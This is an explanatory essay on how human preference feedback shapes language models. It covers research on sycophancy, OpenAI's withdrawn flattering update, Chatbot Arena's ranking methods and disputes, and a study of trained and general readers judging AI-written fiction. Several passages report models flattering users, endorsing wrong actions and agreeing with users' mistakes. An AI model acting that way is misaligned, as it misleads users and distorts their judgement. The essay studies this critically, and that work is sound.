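OpenAI had reason to expect that human feedback would favour agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had tested whether Anthropic's crowd raters favoured it. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model used those features to predict which answer the rater chose. Its predictions were right for about 71% of new pairs, nearly as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data.

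The statistical model estimates the effect of each feature with the others held equal. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of a rater's choice, but even the strongest feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen only from 50% to about 56%. Truthfulness also helped, so being false counted against an answer even when it agreed with the user.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, on 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each, the model scored a correction and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The flattering answer scored higher 95% of the time when the correction only said something like "I don't think that's right." When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the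 flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

The 95% partly reflects how unhelpful a bare correction is. The flattering answers were also unusually strong, because the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. Crowd raters, who weren't allowed to look anything up, mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Unlike ChatGPT users who give a correction a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, these raters weren't the ones being corrected.

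Preference labels can't be the whole cause of sycophancy, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Two forms of sycophancy did increase during that stage, praise for texts the user liked and repetition of the user's mistakes.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues later asked whether the agreement that raters reward is deserved. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. This 10.6-point gap widened to 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim and narrowed to 3.4 points when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In a newer dataset from five countries, the overall gap was only 1.5 points.

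Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That seems right for hired raters. But in votes from Chatbot Arena, the gap was 23.4 points for users who were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Those voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own questions, so they are the closest match to the people who click thumbs in ChatGPT. Even a small gap may still be harmful, because the researchers examined the labels without training a model on them and so did not test the gap's effect.

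### What flattering advice does to people

If people reward flattery because it helps them, a model that flatters is doing its job. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with personal advice. They first compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, with people who had answered the same kinds of questions, and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

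The Decoder quotes one exchange from the study, about someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human answer said that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported two of the experiments in a preprint with the same title. In the experiment they added later, they told some participants that the reply came from a person and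 others that it came from an AI system. Participants trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its flattery influenced them just as much.

People who discussed their own conflict with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and they were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Across the three experiments, participants rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They were also more willing to ask the flattering model for advice again, and often described it as "objective" or "fair".

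Dislike of criticism may explain part of the quality gap, because the alternative reply disapproved of what the person had done and no group received a neutral one. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, so some people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes don't have that weakness, because most outsiders had rejected the participants' position. Participants still preferred advice that made them surer of it, and a thumbs-up would have recorded that preference but not the effect on their judgement.

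### OpenAI's new release rules and the models of 2026

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI committed to treating behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for stopping a release. It said indirect measurements or testers' impressions would be enough, even when A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. The rule doesn't specify how many testers have to object, or how strongly.

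OpenAI also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give feedback before a launch. It promised to announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this one in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

In its first post, OpenAI had promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer more personalisation. Personalisation can itself make models more likely to agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. Without information about the user, the models agreed inappropriately in 0.18% to 47.88% of cases. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o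 Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

On average, the models also agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the writers seemed open to it. The researchers wrote these messages for invented users and meant them to provoke agreement, so the rates don't describe ordinary conversations. None of the 14 models was its developer's newest by the time the study appeared. But the results varied enough between models to show that sycophancy on such tests is avoidable, and that some developers had largely avoided it.

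### Should testers be able to overrule users?

OpenAI makes ChatGPT for its users, and a few employees who find a model slightly off have no obvious right to overrule them. Testers have to imagine whether an answer would help, which users know from experience. People sometimes want encouragement, and much of the agreement that raters reward is deserved. The testers also work for one company and have absorbed its written principles for how a model should behave, so they may share its tastes. Users also helped expose the problem over the weekend by describing what the model had told them, which they couldn't do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating.

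The testers' doubts were also hard to interpret. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27) = 23% chance of having a serious fault. That chance doesn't justify scrapping the update, but it does justify holding it back for a week to find out what is bothering them.

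More A/B testing wouldn't have revealed what the testers had noticed, because a liking for flattery that users share doesn't average out in a larger sample. OpenAI needed to measure sycophancy directly, and Sharma and colleagues had published a set of tests for it in 2023. Those tests mostly cover factual questions and feedback on texts, so they might have missed a model that fuelled anger or encouraged impulsive decisions. But the testers could have written a few dozen messages like those an angry or impulsive user might send, and compared the old and new models' replies.

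## Chatbot Arena: millions of public votes as a measure of models

Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, unlike ChatGPT users who rate a single answer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the website in April 2023. The visitor types any request, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as A and B. The visitor can send as many further messages as they like before voting that A is better, that B is better, that they tie or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

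The site turns the votes into one Bradley–Terry score per model, on a scale where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they chose comparisons because it is hard to get so many people to mark by the same standard. They also give each score a margin of error. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above its own highest plausible score, so models may share a rank when their scores are too close to separate.

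The project became a company called LMArena in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, though The Next Web (2026), covering the same announcement, reported more than 10 million votes. LMArena has told its users that their preferences already affect how developers train models and which ones they release. Since September 2025 it has sold evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies whose models it ranks are its customers. Investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026).

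### Votes compared with careful checking

To test how reliable the votes were, Chiang and colleagues took 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model, faced one of two weaker models. Graduate students at Berkeley judged the same answers without seeing the models' names, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each pair. The crowd agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

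These rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. Two people who each picked it 85% of the time without reading anything would agree on about 75% of pairs. The published win rates make it possible to estimate chance agreement and kappa for each comparison:

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Who is compared | Observed agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
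| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

The last two columns count every verdict as a win or a loss, so including ties would change them somewhat. Even so, a single vote seems to be weak evidence of which of two particular answers an expert would prefer.

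The votes did much better at ranking the models. The crowd and both experts put GPT-4-Turbo far ahead of both opponents. Its win rate against Llama 2 was 81% with the crowd and 87% to 89% with the experts, which correspond to leads of about 254 points and 329 to 370 points. Random errors narrow a lead without reversing it, so a leaderboard can rank clearly different models correctly even if many votes are careless.

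Rankings are less reliable when models are closely matched. Removing a tiny fraction of the votes can change which model comes first on such platforms, according to MIT's *Study* (2026). Giving each model a single score also understates the gaps between similar models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%. This is probably because similar models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so their few differences decide the vote. Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard, but it matters to a developer who wants to know how much a new version improves on the old one.

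### Correct answers, greetings and rising standards

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, studied 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, when the models were much stronger. They selected math questions with a definite answer and had two language models check the responses, keeping the 2,143 cases in which both checkers agreed. In 23% of these, one response was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time. The errors the researchers inspected involved complex formulas or precise calculations, such as taxes, discounts and square roots.

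In another 67% of cases both responses were right, yet voters named a winner in 56% of them. They may have had good reasons, since one correct explanation can be much clearer than another. Votes on bare greetings are harder to explain. The data contained over 1,000 prompts such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner for 79% of them. Many of these votes are probably non-attitudes, like the scores PRISM's participants gave to greetings. They make up less than 1% of the data, so on their own they can't move the ranking much.

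The mix of requests has a larger effect. Chiang and colleagues had expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers, and about 30% of the prompts in the 2025 data concerned software development or AI. Jung and colleagues found that no Claude model ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for data processing and analysis. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics. The overall ranking could badly mislead someone who wants a model for cleaning spreadsheets, even if every voter judged perfectly.

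The ranking can also hide a divided public. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* gives an example with six models, a to f. Suppose 60% of people rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. Each model then beats every model later in the alphabet 60% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry ranking runs from a to f. The top three include the majority's favourite, but they are the minority's three least favourite models. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* shows that a public in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c can produce exactly the same win rates.

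Votes on whether an answer is good enough are less stable than votes on which of two answers is better. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) followed pairs of models whose versions never changed. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, with an increase in every pair. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share didn't change during 2024.

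Chen and colleagues also controlled for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, and the increase remained. The most plausible explanation is that people had become used to better models. This supports the Arena's reliance on comparisons. It also means that "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from different years are hard to combine, even when nobody has changed the guidelines as GlobalLogic did.

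### Longer and more decorated answers

A shared preference for appearance is a bigger risk to the ranking than careless voting, because it doesn't cancel out across many votes. Length can make an answer look thorough, and headings, bullet points and bold type can make it look organised, before voters have checked any facts.

Length had already accounted for part of the trained models' advantage in OpenAI's summarisation project. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that much of the measured gain from RLHF came with longer answers. Training models on a reward that counted only length reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary reward models. The reward models had learned from preference data in which longer answers tended to win, and lengthening an answer was an easy way to raise its score.

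The problem became hard to ignore on the Arena in 2024, when GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked above Anthropic's Claude. The software engineer Sean Goedecke says GPT-4o mini was clearly the worse model, and that the organisers introduced "style control" to fix this. He suggests that people who ask a question just to compare answers are easily impressed by padding, while someone who has to repair a program will prefer whichever model fixes it fastest.

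Voters don't seem to favor longer responses on every kind of question. Jung and colleagues found that, on math questions both models had answered correctly, 50% of the winning responses were concise, 48% were elaborate, and 39% had a rich structure such as steps or tables. A language model assigned these labels, so the percentages are approximate.

### How style control works

Style control adds measurements of each answer's appearance to the Bradley–Terry formula. In simplified form:

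log-odds that A wins = (score of A − score of B) + w × (length of A − length of B) + similar terms for headings, lists and other formatting

The regression estimates the scores and the style weights, such as w, together. It can separate them because a model's answers vary in style. Suppose model A wins 70% of its battles with model B when its answer is much longer, but 57% when the two answers are equally long. If A's answer is much longer in three-quarters of the battles and equally long in the rest, A wins about 67% overall, which is a lead of 121 points without style control. Style control reduces the lead to 49 points, which is what A would have if the answers were always equally long, and attributes the other 72 points to style.

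Goedecke says that Anthropic's models rose, as expected, once the Arena applied the correction, because they used less padding and formatting. The correction helped in comparing a brief model with a wordy one, but the regression doesn't show why longer answers won. Model A's answer may be longer, for example, because it includes a step of a proof that model B left out. Voters who choose that answer are rewarding the extra step, but the regression attributes part of their choice to length. Style control would then penalise A for being thorough and favour a model whose answers are short because they are incomplete.

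A cleaner test of whether voters favor length would show them two versions of the same answer, one padded with sentences that add nothing. If voters preferred the padded version, the extra length alone would explain it. Ordinary Arena votes can't provide this test because the two answers in a battle differ in content as well as length.

Style control also corrects only for features the organisers have measured. LMArena later noticed that recent models were more emotionally expressive and introduced a separate "sentiment control". A false claim in a confident tone can still win votes without extra words or formatting. The correction changes only the ranking, so developers who train on the recorded votes still get the voters' original choices, including any preference for length.

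### The Llama 4 Maverick that Meta tuned for voters

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta had entered a different version in the Arena, tuned to appeal to voters, and it reached second place. According to Surge AI, which sells human ratings, when asked the time, this version replied with bullet points, bold type and emojis without answering the question.

In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), the Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in a podcast interview, also quoted by Willison, that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be "way at the top". He said the released model ranked lower because it had no such tuning.

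Voters may have preferred the tuned version, so its high rank wasn't necessarily a measurement error. But the leaderboard harmed users by describing a model they couldn't download. And if a company can move a model that far by changing its manner, as Zuckerberg's account indicates, a high rank may reveal little about ability.

### Choosing the best of 27 variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private variants on the Arena in the month before the Llama 4 release. The researchers combined records of about two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025 and identified private models in a sample they collected in early 2025. Google had ten private variants in that sample and academic laboratories had none. A company could see how all its variants scored and make only the best one public.

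Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and had entered its own models. They disclose this and say the study grew out of their experience submitting those models. The others came from universities and a non-profit institute.

Selective publication raises scores even when the variants are equally good. Suppose all 27 have a true score of 1,300 and the Arena measures each with a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will be about 1,320 on average. The company publishes only that score, while a competitor that submits one equally good model can expect 1,300.

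Fresh votes reduce this advantage, because the lucky variant is no luckier than any other from then on. If the published score combines old and new votes, the excess shrinks in proportion to the share of old ones:

| Variants tested | Expected excess at selection | After as many new votes as old | After nine times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points | 1.5 points |
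| 27 | 20 points | 10 points | 2 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points | 2.2 points |

Private variants usually do differ, in which case part of the gain is real. If the true scores of the 27 variants also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best measured score will be about 28 points above the average. About half of that lead is luck and will fade. The rest is a real advantage with Arena voters, which may come from better answers or from a style that voters like.

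Singh and colleagues also tested the site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. The researchers then entered two versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

### Who gets the prompts and votes

The Arena gives companies data as well as rankings. A company that hosts its own model receives every prompt the Arena sends to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. In their sample, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small company.

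To test how much such data could help, the researchers fine-tuned models on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. They then measured the models' win rates on ArenaHard, a fixed set of difficult Arena prompts, with a language model judging the responses. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. The added Arena data brought only limited benefits on other tasks, so the models had mostly learned to do well on this kind of prompt with this kind of judge.

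They also found that the Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it had officially listed only 47 as retired. If the Arena drops old models while visitors' requests change, the remaining comparisons may no longer place old and new models on the same scale.

Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish the score of every variant and to limit private testing, for example to three variants per company at a time. They also wanted it to pair models mainly to reduce uncertainty, retire open and closed models at equal rates, and announce every retirement.

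### The Arena's reply

The Arena disputed most of the criticisms in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*:

| Criticism | The Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing can add about 100 points to a score | That number comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. The real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it falls to zero as new votes arrive. |
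| Identical models received different scores | Their margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. |
| An unstated policy let favoured companies test privately | The policy has been public since March 2024. Any company may test as many variants as capacity allows, and Cohere had tested nine models since January 2025. |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The experiment used 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, with no human votes. |
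| Open models account for only 8.8% of the data | The share is 40.9% if open-weight models such as Llama count as open. |
| Models from large companies appear more often | The site shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. |

The Arena is right to question the 100-point gain. The simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. Their paper is also inconsistent, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for 20 variants in another. The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues' estimates of 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models add up to 38.6%, close to the Arena's figure.

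Both sides are describing the same result for the identical models. A 17-point gap is unremarkable when each score has a margin of about 20, but four other models ranked within that gap. Anyone allowed to submit twice and keep the better score benefits from this noise.

The Arena's defence of private testing is weaker. The Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that companies may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy hadn't made this clear. A rule open to everyone also mainly helps those who know about it and have many variants to test. The reply on sampling explains why strong models appear more often, but their developers still gain an advantage in data.

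LMArena also promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. Readers could then see that the score might be inflated, as in the example above. But a company that tested exactly ten variants would avoid the label, and its expected excess at selection would still be 15 points. None of the promised changes would make companies publish the scores of variants they had dropped.

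### Surge AI's re-reading of 500 votes

Surge AI argues that the votes themselves are the problem. It says it re-read 500 of them and disagreed with 52%. In one case, the voter preferred an answer claiming that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, although the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

The 52% is much harder to assess, because Surge doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who re-read them or how it counted ties. If it drew them at random and counted only clear wins, voters would have done slightly worse than a coin toss. That is hard to reconcile with the 74% success rate on mathematical questions, even allowing for subjects where facts are harder to check. Surge also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells expert ratings and has since launched Antidote, a rival leaderboard on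 which specialists grade answers in their own fields.

Surge also gives no measurements for its claim that visitors vote after two seconds. *RSI Arena* (2026) offers a rough comparison from a smaller site, with four days of voting at a language-modelling conference and online, using the same four choices. The organisers discarded votes cast too quickly for someone to have read both answers, along with other noisy votes, and kept 1,291 of 1,685. They rejected nearly a quarter, even though the voters probably knew more about language models than most people. But voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks in which one answer was off-topic, so most were at least reading enough to notice what the answers were about.

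### Rankings based on experts' prompts

In November 2025 the Arena answered complaints about casual voting by launching Arena Expert, a ranking that includes only the hardest prompts from expert users. It also ranks models on prompts associated with particular occupations. A 2026 Arena help page lists both rankings as filters on the main leaderboard.

The expert ranking can differ sharply from the general one. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models in December 2025, with style control applied to both rankings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1,460 and 1,465 on general prompts, but 1,545 and 1,440 on expert prompts. With that 105-point gap, Claude would win about 65% of their expert battles. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while the others lost 9. Versions of GPT-4o lost between 29 and 39 points.

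LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. Harder questions could also produce them, since two models that both write a good holiday itinerary may differ greatly on a problem in tax law. Jung and colleagues found large changes in rank between topics without selecting for expert voters. To find out how much the voter's expertise matters, the Arena would need specialists and ordinary visitors to judge the same pairs of answers, as Chiang and colleagues did on a small scale in 2024.

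## Trained writers and general readers judging fiction

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon showed 28 trained writers and 516 general readers the same pairs of short literary passages, one written by a person and one by a language model. They asked which passage in each pair was better written. The trained writers mostly chose the human passage, while the general readers leaned towards the AI one.

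### The writers, the models and the readers

The researchers worked with five doctoral students in English literature to choose 50 authors, including Virginia Woolf, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang, and prepare an assignment for each. Each assignment contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of another passage. The task was to turn that summary into up to 450 words of prose in that style.

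Three people each wrote a passage for every author. They were paid $75 a passage and had no time limit. The researchers gave the same assignments to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024. Each model wrote one passage per author, which made 150 pairs.

Nearly all the human writers held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts, the usual American degree in creative writing. All 28 later served as the trained readers, though nobody judged their own work. The general readers were college graduates from the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, the website that also supplied PRISM's participants. Three trained and 19 general readers compared each pair for writing quality. Readers also judged which passage was closer to the author's style, with the original in front of them.

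The researchers didn't tell readers which passages came from a model. Readers had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or had a language model write the explanations. The time check was lenient, because two 450-word passages take nearly four minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

### Reading the odds ratios

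The study reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. A passage that wins 75% of the time has odds of three to one, or 3. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two passages to choose from, odds of 3 for one mean odds of 1/3 for the other, and the ratio between them is 9. The published ratio is therefore the square of the ordinary odds:

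odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))², where p = share of comparisons that the AI passage wins

For an odds ratio of 1.87, the square root is 1.37, and 1.37 / 2.37 gives a win rate of 58%. The paper prints that probability and three others, and all four fit the formula. The remaining win rates below come from the same calculation. (The fine-tuned models had extra training on the author's own books.)

| AI passages and question | Trained readers: odds ratio | AI chosen | General readers: odds ratio | AI chosen |
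|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, writing quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompted, match to author's style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, writing quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, match to author's style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

Trained readers chose the human passages about two and a half to three times as often as the AI ones. The paper describes their ratios as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing, which encourages people to read 0.13 as ordinary odds. That would mean trained readers chose the AI passage only 12% of the time.

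Trained readers also agreed with each other much more than general readers did. For the quality of prompted passages, kappa was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. Combined with the win rates, these figures imply that two trained readers agreed on about 77% of pairs (61% expected by chance) and two general readers on about 55% (51% expected by chance).

One general reader's choice is therefore very weak evidence about a particular pair. The overall preference for AI passages is still unlikely to be due to chance, because it is based on 2,850 judgements and the margin of error is only about 55% to 59%. But the preference may not be widespread. If general readers had tossed a coin for 85% of their choices and preferred the AI passage in the other 15%, the result would also be about 57%. Showing the same readers some pairs twice would help to distinguish a widespread preference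 from mostly random choices, but the study reports no such repeats.

### Pooling the two groups

A developer who collected these preference labels without recording who gave them would have to pool them. If every reader contributed equally, the 28 trained readers would supply 5% of the labels, and AI passages would win 0.05 × 27% + 0.95 × 57%, or about 56% of comparisons. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on the pool would score the AI passage 0.23 points higher on average. A model trained only on the trained readers' labels would score the human passage 1.02 points higher.

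Trained readers would have to supply about 24% of the judgements for the pool to split evenly between AI and human writing. In the study they supplied three of the 22 judgements on each prompted pair, or 14%, and at that share AI writing wins 53% of the time. If the developer gave each group half the weight, AI writing would win only 42% of the time. The kind of writing the reward model favours therefore depends on whom the developer recruits, and cost favours recruiting general readers. The study paid trained readers $7.50 per quality comparison and general readers about $15 an hour, or $1.25 for a five-minute comparison.

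Weighting raters by how well they match the consensus, as Huang and colleagues do, could reduce the trained readers' influence further, since they are a small minority in this pool.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion study of the same 28 trained writers and 131 general readers, found that the two groups also disagreed about which model wrote best. Among the prompted models, Claude did best with the trained writers and GPT-4o with the general readers, so the winner of a leaderboard would have depended on who voted. The study counts the passage chosen by most of a pair's readers as the winner of that pair. By that count, trained writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of prompted pairs. This is higher than the 73% of individual judgements because taking the majority in each pair amplifies an existing preference.

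### The reasons readers gave

General readers mostly praised passages that flowed well, seemed organised or were easy to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they tended to call a passage moving or powerful without saying what made it so. Trained readers wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words compared with 79 for general readers, and more often quoted particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the rhythm of sentences, and they objected when a passage explained what it had already shown.

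One assignment, in the style of the American novelist Tony Tulathimutte, was about a man who comes out by email and gets disappointingly mild replies. GPT-4o compared the man's draft subject lines to tarot cards and the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three trained readers chose the human passage. Two objected to the tarot cards, two to the spaghetti, and two to an ending that repeated the point.

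The wording of the question may explain part of the difference between the groups. Readers were told to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, with fluency described as natural and smooth writing. A general reader who chose the passage that flowed better was following those instructions closely. Trained readers had the same instructions but seem to have added standards from their own education. The two groups may therefore have differed partly over what "better written" meant, as raters can differ over what "helpful" means.

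A general reader who judged an imitation of David Foster Wallace asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Chakrabarty and Dhillon treat the complaint as understandable but mistaken, because Wallace was known for long sentences. It is a mistake if the reader was asked to judge Wallace's style, but if the reader was asked to judge writing quality, they had no original for comparison and may have found the passage tiring.

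### The reversal after fine-tuning

The researchers then fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought the authors' books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage. They trained each copy to produce its author's passages from the descriptions, leaving out the passage that the assignment was based on. Each fine-tuned model wrote one new passage, which competed against the three human passages for that author.

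After fine-tuning, trained readers chose the AI passage for quality 58% of the time, and general readers 70%. The change is clearest for GPT-4o, which by majority count won 12% of its pairs with trained readers when prompted and roughly five times that share when fine-tuned. In the Tulathimutte example, all three trained readers preferred the fine-tuned passage to the human passage that had beaten the prompted one, and they praised the fine-tuned passage's distinctive voice. A general reader found the fine-tuned passage hard to follow and the human one clearer, so a preference for clarity doesn't always favour AI.

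The comparison slightly favored the fine-tuned models. They were trained on an author's complete works, on average 583 times as much text as the prompts contained, while the human writers received only 20 samples. The researchers also had GPT-4o correct errors and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned models' passages, and in rare cases they regenerated passages that had omitted part of the summary or copied the author's words. At least one human passage still had a spelling mistake when readers judged it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also acknowledge that people who write well in their own voice may be poor mimics.

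The paper also reports that fine-tuned passages won most comparisons on quality for 28 of the 30 authors. That count combines the two groups, and 21 of the 24 readers for each pair were general readers, so it mainly reflects their taste. It can't show for how many authors the trained readers preferred the AI passages.

### What trained readers disliked

Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, trained readers were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more AI-like, but general readers showed no such tendency.

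Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether clichés explained this aversion. A language model listed the possible clichés in each passage, and a phrase counted only if two of the researchers agreed that it was one. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's score and the trained readers' choices. Adding two other style features raised this to 25%. After fine-tuning, clichés explained almost none of the link.

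Most of the trained readers' aversion to prompted text therefore came from something the three features didn't measure. It may have been subtler faults of the kind they described in their explanations. But some may have recognised AI writing without a label and marked it down for that reason. In later interviews, several said they were normally good at spotting AI text, and one said "you want to always be picking the person". Their choices after fine-tuning can't settle which explanation is right, because they might have been just as biased against any passage they recognised as AI-written.

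### Does preference training cause the familiar style?

The paper quotes the novelist Vauhini Vara, who calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". One explanation is that models can write in other ways but have learned from raters to write like this. Chakrabarty and colleagues lean towards this explanation, attributing GPT-4o's safe and polite prose to guardrails added in post-training, the stage that includes RLHF.

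Their results fit the explanation but don't test it. General readers slightly preferred the prompted passages, as one would expect if similar people's choices had shaped the models. Fine-tuning then removed most of the familiar habits at a median cost of $81 per author, which suggests that GPT-4o didn't need to learn to write from scratch. But the study included no version of GPT-4o from before its preference training, so the habits might also have come from the sample answers that models imitate before RLHF, or from the text they first learned from.

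Fine-tuning might also have taught GPT-4o something new instead of releasing an ability it already had. In that case, one might expect better results for authors with more books, but there was no such pattern, even though the number of books ranged from two by Tulathimutte to 22 by Haruki Murakami. This is weak evidence against new learning, because the researchers trained on the works of Murakami and three other authors only once and on everyone else's three times.

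Other researchers have compared models more directly, using a measure called the Creativity Index. It rates a text as more original when less of it can be pieced together from snippets found on the web. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) cite findings that training on human preferences, such as RLHF, lowered the index by about 30%, and that professional authors scored 66% higher than language models. The 30% drop supports the idea that preference training makes wording more conventional. But a string of random words would also be hard to find on the web, so a higher index doesn't necessarily mean better writing.

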